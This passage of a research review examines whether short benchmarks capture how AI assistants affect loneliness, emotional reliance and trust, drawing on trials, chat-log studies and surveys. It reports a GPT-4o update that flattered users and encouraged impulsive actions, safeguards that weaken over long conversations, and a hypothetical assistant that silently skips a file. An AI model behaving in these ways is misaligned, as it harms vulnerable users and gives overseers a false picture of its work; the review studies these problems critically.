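The users changed too. Their messages got about 4.3% shorter each day, which would make messages on the last day a little over half as long as on the first. In interviews, several people described learning to phrase things so that PAIR would respond well. One deliberately kept her opening short because she knew it would ask a follow-up question. Part of the rise in helpfulness may therefore reflect people getting better at using the system. A benchmark that simulates a new user for every conversation cannot detect this.

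PAIR's results are encouraging but limited. The study had no control group, five of the original 24 participants withdrew, and payment depended partly on how many days people completed. People receiving psychological treatment could not take part. The rise of 0.2 points is small, and participants still complained that PAIR gave repetitive advice and did not retain their corrections.

### Why the results differ

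| Study | People and length | What participants did | Comparison | Loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | Talked to a steered model about feelings or politics | Other versions and topics | No effect of warmth; slightly worse with emotional topics |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Talked to ChatGPT by text or voice | Other topics and formats | No effect of assigned condition |
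| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults, 4 weeks | Had a daily personal conversation with any AI tool | Carrying on as usual | Worse |
| Li, Folk and colleagues | 296 students, 2 weeks | Texted a supportive chatbot | Texting a student; a short journal | Same as journal; texting a student was better |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Chatted with Replika | Word games | No overall effect |
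| De Freitas and colleagues | One session or 7 days | Talked to an AI companion | Doing nothing, videos or a person; a control group over 7 days | Less loneliness |
| Quan and colleagues | 19 adults, 2 weeks | Discussed daily events with PAIR | None | Better mood after sessions; loneliness not measured |

Some of the disagreement is only about sample size. With the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level), a comparison of two groups of n people can detect a difference of about

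2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. Fréget and colleagues planned for about 4,000 people in each group at the end of the trial, which gives 0.06. With about 90 people in each group, Guingrich and Graziano could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4, and Fang and colleagues, with about 330 for each topic, differences of about 0.2. Adjusting for people's initial scores makes a study somewhat more sensitive, but not enough to close that gap. If personal conversations with AI make people lonelier by a tenth of a standard deviation, the French trial would almost certainly find it and the two smaller ones would probably miss it. "No effect" in a small trial and "more loneliness" in a very large one can therefore both be accurate reports of the same small harm.

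The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. Kirk's and Fang's participants all talked to an AI, so their trials test whether its manner, the topic or the format makes a difference. They don't test whether people would be better off without it. Only the French trial compared a month of personal AI conversations to ordinary life. In Li's trial, the chatbot seemed to be no help when compared with a fellow student, but it also seemed to do no harm when compared with a journal.

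Instructions may explain another part. The French participants had to talk about personal matters every day, whether or not they felt the need, while more than half of PAIR's sessions began when something had just happened. Kirk's participants who discussed emotional topics also fared slightly worse than those who debated politics with the same models, which suggests that having to discuss one's feelings every day can cause some of the harm. Fang and colleagues found no such effect of personal topics, but their trial was smaller.

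People also respond differently to support when it comes from the source they wanted. Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Among the 944 people in the final sample, the AI clearly outscored the human stranger only with those who had wanted an AI. Trials that assign everyone to a chatbot may therefore underestimate what willing users get from it. The experiments also raise a concern, because afterwards 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

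The model's effect is the hardest to isolate because Llama-3.1, Replika, ChatGPT and a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 differ in ability, memory and purpose, and no trial compared them under the same conditions. PAIR's ratings might have risen because the model was better, because its notes recorded corrections, or because the volunteers who stayed were the ones who liked it. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI support, which found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less.

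### Benchmark scores and these outcomes

None of these trials tested whether benchmark scores predict how people fare. Most used a single system, so they produced no ranking of systems to compare with a benchmark's.

Kirk's trial came nearest to testing what benchmarks miss, because it used five versions of a model that people responded to differently. The researchers ran differently steered versions on 12 benchmarks to check that steering had not damaged the model. Within the range used in the trial, most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's, although people became more attached to some versions than to others. General exam scores would therefore not have shown this difference, but the sycophancy test detected it. None of the 12 benchmarks tested companionship or long-term cooperation.

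Results from two studies bear on the skills that emotional benchmarks score. In the PAIR study, the model estimated how pleasant each user's mood was from their account of events, and its estimates correlated at 0.67 with people's own ratings. Yet the size of its errors had almost no relation to how well understood people felt in that session. People gave high marks for understanding in nearly every session, which leaves little variation to explain, but the result is still a reason not to treat accurate emotion recognition as a measure of good support. In Shi's experiments, people felt more empathy from the AI when they had wanted to talk to it, but a model judge that saw only the transcripts rated the AI as equally empathetic either way.

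As an inexpensive first check, anyone with the steering vector could run Kirk's five versions of the model through CompanionBench and see whether the scores track how appealing each version was in the first session, how attached people were to it after four weeks, or neither. Five versions of one model would give only a rough answer. The check could not use wellbeing as the outcome, because wellbeing did not differ between the warmer and colder versions.

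## What is seen in deployed assistants

In most of the trials, researchers told people how often to talk to a model and sometimes what to talk about. Users of a deployed assistant decide both for themselves, so company logs and surveys can show how many people come to rely on one emotionally, though they are less informative about how that reliance affects people.

### How common emotional use is

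Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. Each classifier is a language model that answers one question, such as whether the user is seeking support or the assistant has used a pet name. The researchers, from OpenAI and MIT, concentrated on spoken conversations because they expected voice to bring out more emotion. They focused most on "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day.

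About 6,000 of these power users spoke mainly English. For most of them, a typical classifier flagged fewer than 1% of their conversations, or none. The classifiers regularly flagged conversations from the top tenth of users, and for a few people they flagged more than half of all conversations. Emotional use was probably even rarer in typed conversations, because in an earlier sample most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones.

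OpenAI's research summary *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that effects on a small group of users may not show up in platform-wide averages. Benchmarks that report averages have the same problem. If an update made one user in 50 half a point lonelier on a five-point scale and did not affect the rest, the average would change by 0.01 points.

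The researchers also checked whether power users became more emotional over the three months of the study. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that set off a classifier. Most of the lines were flat or falling, and a small group rose. The typical power user therefore did not show the build-up in emotional use that critics of short tests might expect. For the people whose lines rose, it is impossible to tell from the logs whether ChatGPT caused the increase or something had happened in their lives.

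In a late 2024 survey with 4,076 replies, only a minority of power users and of a random sample of voice users considered ChatGPT a friend. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although OpenAI had first offered the voice mode only on phones. In a study that ran to July 2025, nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*.

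Surveys give much higher figures than logs, partly because they count people rather than conversations. If a student asks ChatGPT 99 questions about homework and one about a breakup, only 1% of her questions in the logs are emotional, but she can truthfully tell a survey that she has asked AI for personal advice. Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries for a study published in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of them had used AI as a companion. Two papers on companion products, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), cite American surveys with very different results.

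| People surveyed | Use counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 15–22, 16 countries | Asking AI for advice | 68% | Gault |
| Aged 15–22, 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% | Gault |
| US teenagers | Having used an AI companion | About 75% | Zhang and colleagues |
| US teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% | Nguyen and colleagues |
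| US adults | Companionship | 4% | Nguyen and colleagues |

The gap between 12% and 75% for American teenagers is too large to come from sampling alone. It probably reflects differences in how the surveys defined a companion and in whether their questions were about using a type of product or using AI for a particular purpose. Even the lowest figure in the table, 4% of American adults, is around ten million people, enough to support the critics' premise that people use assistants in ways where emotional alignment matters.

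Gallup also asked young people who had an AI friend to rate the relationship. Almost half of those in Australia called it high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. If the two groups were using broadly similar products, a benchmark with a single panel of judges could not represent both.

### Companion products

Some people confide in ChatGPT, a general assistant, but reliance looks more common on Character.AI and Replika, which offer characters to talk to. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of these two products, excluding pure role-play. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other sources of support or weakens a person's own judgement. They looked for evidence of harm separately, because someone can rely heavily on a companion without being harmed.

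At least one behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations. Nguyen and colleagues argue that tests of single replies miss such risks. For example, a sympathetic reply to somebody who would rather stay in than see friends may be fine once, but repeating it fifty times may help to keep that person at home. Open models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, so a developer could look for such patterns automatically.

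However, the donors were volunteers, and a long conversation has more chances than a short one to contain at least one worrying turn. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the average history covered 92 days, but the median covered only 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours. A 20-turn benchmark may be a reasonable match for the median donor, but it is a poor match for the few people with very long histories, who are the ones the critics worry about.

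A product's type also doesn't reliably predict how people use it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots, 42.3% described theirs as a supportive companion and 40.5% as a tool, assistant or system. General assistants therefore need tests of emotional skill too, and users of companion products may want help with tasks such as writing an essay.

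### What a year of surveys can show

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over 12 months. Participants reported how emotionally isolated they felt and how often they used chatbots for social purposes. These purposes included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use.

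Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. They measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection.

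Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months with a chatbot would hardly change it. That is plausible, since a person can feel isolated for a while without deciding that they have no friends. The two results could also reflect a small effect that only one measure detected, or one of them could be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

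In their design, chatbot use comes before the isolation it predicts, but this doesn't establish cause, because something else may lead to both. Someone whose marriage is slowly failing may start confiding in a chatbot in March and feel cut off by July, whether or not the chatbot made any difference. The surveys asked about major events such as breakups, but they could miss a marriage that has been failing for a long time and hasn't ended.

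The timing is weaker in *Living with AI Companions*, although its surveys were a year apart. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Leaving out the adjustments for things like age, their main model is

W₂ = aW₁ + bX₂ + cX₁,

where W is wellbeing, X is social engagement with chatbots (for example, how large a part they play in daily life), and 1 and 2 stand for the first and second surveys. The estimate of c was close to zero, so earlier engagement did not directly predict later wellbeing. The paper's finding that sustained engagement goes with lower wellbeing depends on b, which links engagement and wellbeing in the same survey. If a person lost their job in between, began talking to chatbots more and became unhappy, b would be negative even if the chatbots were harmless.

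The claim that chatbots displace human company has the same problem. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. But Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only in the second survey, so people may equally have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. The estimated effects are also small. Using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the start predicted, through continued engagement, wellbeing only 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

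Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower wellbeing. A statistical correction adjusts for these differences but can't fully account for unmeasured reasons for leaving. The researchers also had no record of how Character.AI changed its models during the study, so nobody can match the results to a benchmark score.

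A smaller panel suggests that what people use AI for matters more than how often they use it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment. During the experiment, people assigned to social and emotional conversations with AI became more attached to it but no more dependent on it. A year later, people who had reported stronger motives for using AI, even purely practical ones, had more trouble controlling their use. Turning to AI to manage feelings accounted for more of this link than how often they used it.

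Part of that result may come from counting the same behaviour twice. The questionnaire on problematic use covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to the emotional use that is supposed to explain problematic use. Suh, Hadley and Saha also measured problematic use only at the end, so they can't show that it increased.

One panel study found mixed results. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt supported by a chatbot at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. A model designed to separate lasting differences between students from changes within each student did not produce a usable result.

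Only random assignment removes these doubts. The French trial by Fréget and colleagues found that daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier, which supports the pessimistic reading of the panels. However, its participants had to talk to an AI every day, whereas people in the panels could stop when it no longer helped. The trial that Fang and colleagues ran alongside OpenAI's log analysis cannot settle the question because everyone in it used ChatGPT.

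### The update that passed its tests

OpenAI's own tests failed to stop an update that made ChatGPT worse for people emotionally. The update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, came out on 25 April 2025 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

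In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI described how the update had got through three kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared tasks before release, generally looked good. OpenAI concluded that they had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it. These tests lacked the signals that would have shown a problem with sycophancy.
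- Expert testers used the model by hand, and some felt that it was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. The company released the update anyway.

The fuller account describes a failure in what the company measured, although critics of short tests can point to the first statement. The offline evaluations did not measure the right quality, and the company took users' approval in the A/B tests as a sign that the model was good for them. Running the same tests for a month would not have corrected either mistake. A short test could have caught the change. Kirk and colleagues used one to detect differences in sycophancy between steered versions of a model. The human testers also noticed something wrong before release, without weeks of use.

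Short A/B tests can miss the consequences of an assistant's reply. A user may enjoy hearing that an angry message to her sister is justified, and rate the reply highly. If her sister then stops speaking to her, the rating doesn't change. To record that harm, researchers would have to follow users for longer and ask them about more than the reply.

A/B tests also include few of the people most at risk. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them, and harm to all seven would barely change the average result.

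### Safeguards that weaken

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that as a conversation grows longer, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company published the post as a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide drew attention to how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly gives a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that violates its safeguards.

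This model would pass a test that sends one message about suicide and grades the reply, because its first reply is right and the failure comes later. It would also pass a benchmark with thousands of such messages, since each one starts a new conversation. The GPT-4o update, by contrast, was sycophantic from the start. This is the best example from a deployed assistant of the critics' claim that long interactions bring out behaviour that short ones do not. However, OpenAI described the failure as a possibility and gave no measured rate, so the example does not show how often safeguards fail or whether they are more reliable in some models than in others.

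A developer can test whether an assistant's replies change over a long conversation without spending months on it. The developer sends the same message at the beginning and again after hundreds of turns, which a computer can generate, and compares the replies. This test would not reproduce a person coming back on many separate days. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) points out that ChatGPT's ability to refer to earlier conversations makes it even harder to keep safeguards consistent.

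### What OpenAI added to its tests

OpenAI has since started testing for emotional reliance. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported that the share of replies meeting those standards rose from 50% to 97% for emotional dependency and from 77% to 91% for suicide. OpenAI also said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

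OpenAI published baseline results in an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document in which it describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. The new tests compare the default model of August 2025 with the version launched on 3 October. Language models grade the replies on whether they break OpenAI's policies.

A test like this checks what the assistant says to someone who is becoming dependent. In an example that heise online quotes, ChatGPT tells a user that it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace them. The reply is sensible, and a model that encouraged the user to give up on people would deserve a lower score. But the user may still feel understood and come back the next evening. A rise from 50% to 97% means that the model follows the policy far more often in the test, but it doesn't show whether fewer people become dependent.

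OpenAI is unusually well placed to find out, because it could release a new version to a random half of users first, then use classifiers like those of Phang and colleagues to see whether signs of dependence become less common in that half. But the researchers themselves believe that users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and agree to take part. A study limited to volunteers would meet that condition, though the people who rely on ChatGPT most might not volunteer.

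Later work tested more directly whether a model can recognise a risk that only becomes clear gradually. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant summaries containing safety-related context, and safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries did no damage, which OpenAI wanted to check, but it also means that ordinary preference tests would not have detected their benefit.

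OpenAI has also described new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These meet part of the critics' demand, as long as the simulated users behave like people in distress. The simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested in customer service were more polite and forthcoming than real customers, and someone in a crisis may be neither. OpenAI's evaluations also concentrate on acute danger and policy breaches, so they might miss a user who is in no danger but has gradually stopped calling her friends.

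### Trust over months of shared work

There is much less evidence on lasting cooperation with deployed assistants. The log analysis and the panels covered feelings and habits of use, not whether an assistant had been a reliable partner in shared work. An unreliable assistant might skip part of a job because a file is missing and hand over the result without mentioning it.

An omission like this is closer to a defection than most of what happens in a conversation, because the assistant leaves its partner with a false picture of the work. Someone who discovers in June that an assistant skipped a file in March may start checking everything it has done since. A short test could detect the omission by removing a file and checking whether the assistant reports the problem, but it would not measure how long people take to notice or whether they trust the assistant again afterwards.

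Researchers have followed some workers for a year, but mainly to see how the workers' own habits and skills changed. Suh, Hadley and Saha describe two such studies. Kobiella and colleagues returned to knowledge workers after a year and found that they had moved from experimenting with language models to using them more selectively. Ehsan and colleagues studied cancer specialists for a year and found that immediate gains in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement.

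The study of cancer specialists is a good argument for longer tests at work, since a test of performance in the first month would have recorded only the gains. But the loss was in the doctors' abilities, and an assistant could cause that while being honest and cooperative. To learn about cooperation, researchers would need to know whether people had to keep repeating the same corrections, which users in Mehri and colleagues' simulation did less often once the assistant had a memory. They would also need to know whether people gave the assistant larger tasks over time or took work back after it failed at it. Coding agents already leave records of much of this, so companies could study it as they have studied emotional use, with the consent of the people whose work it is.
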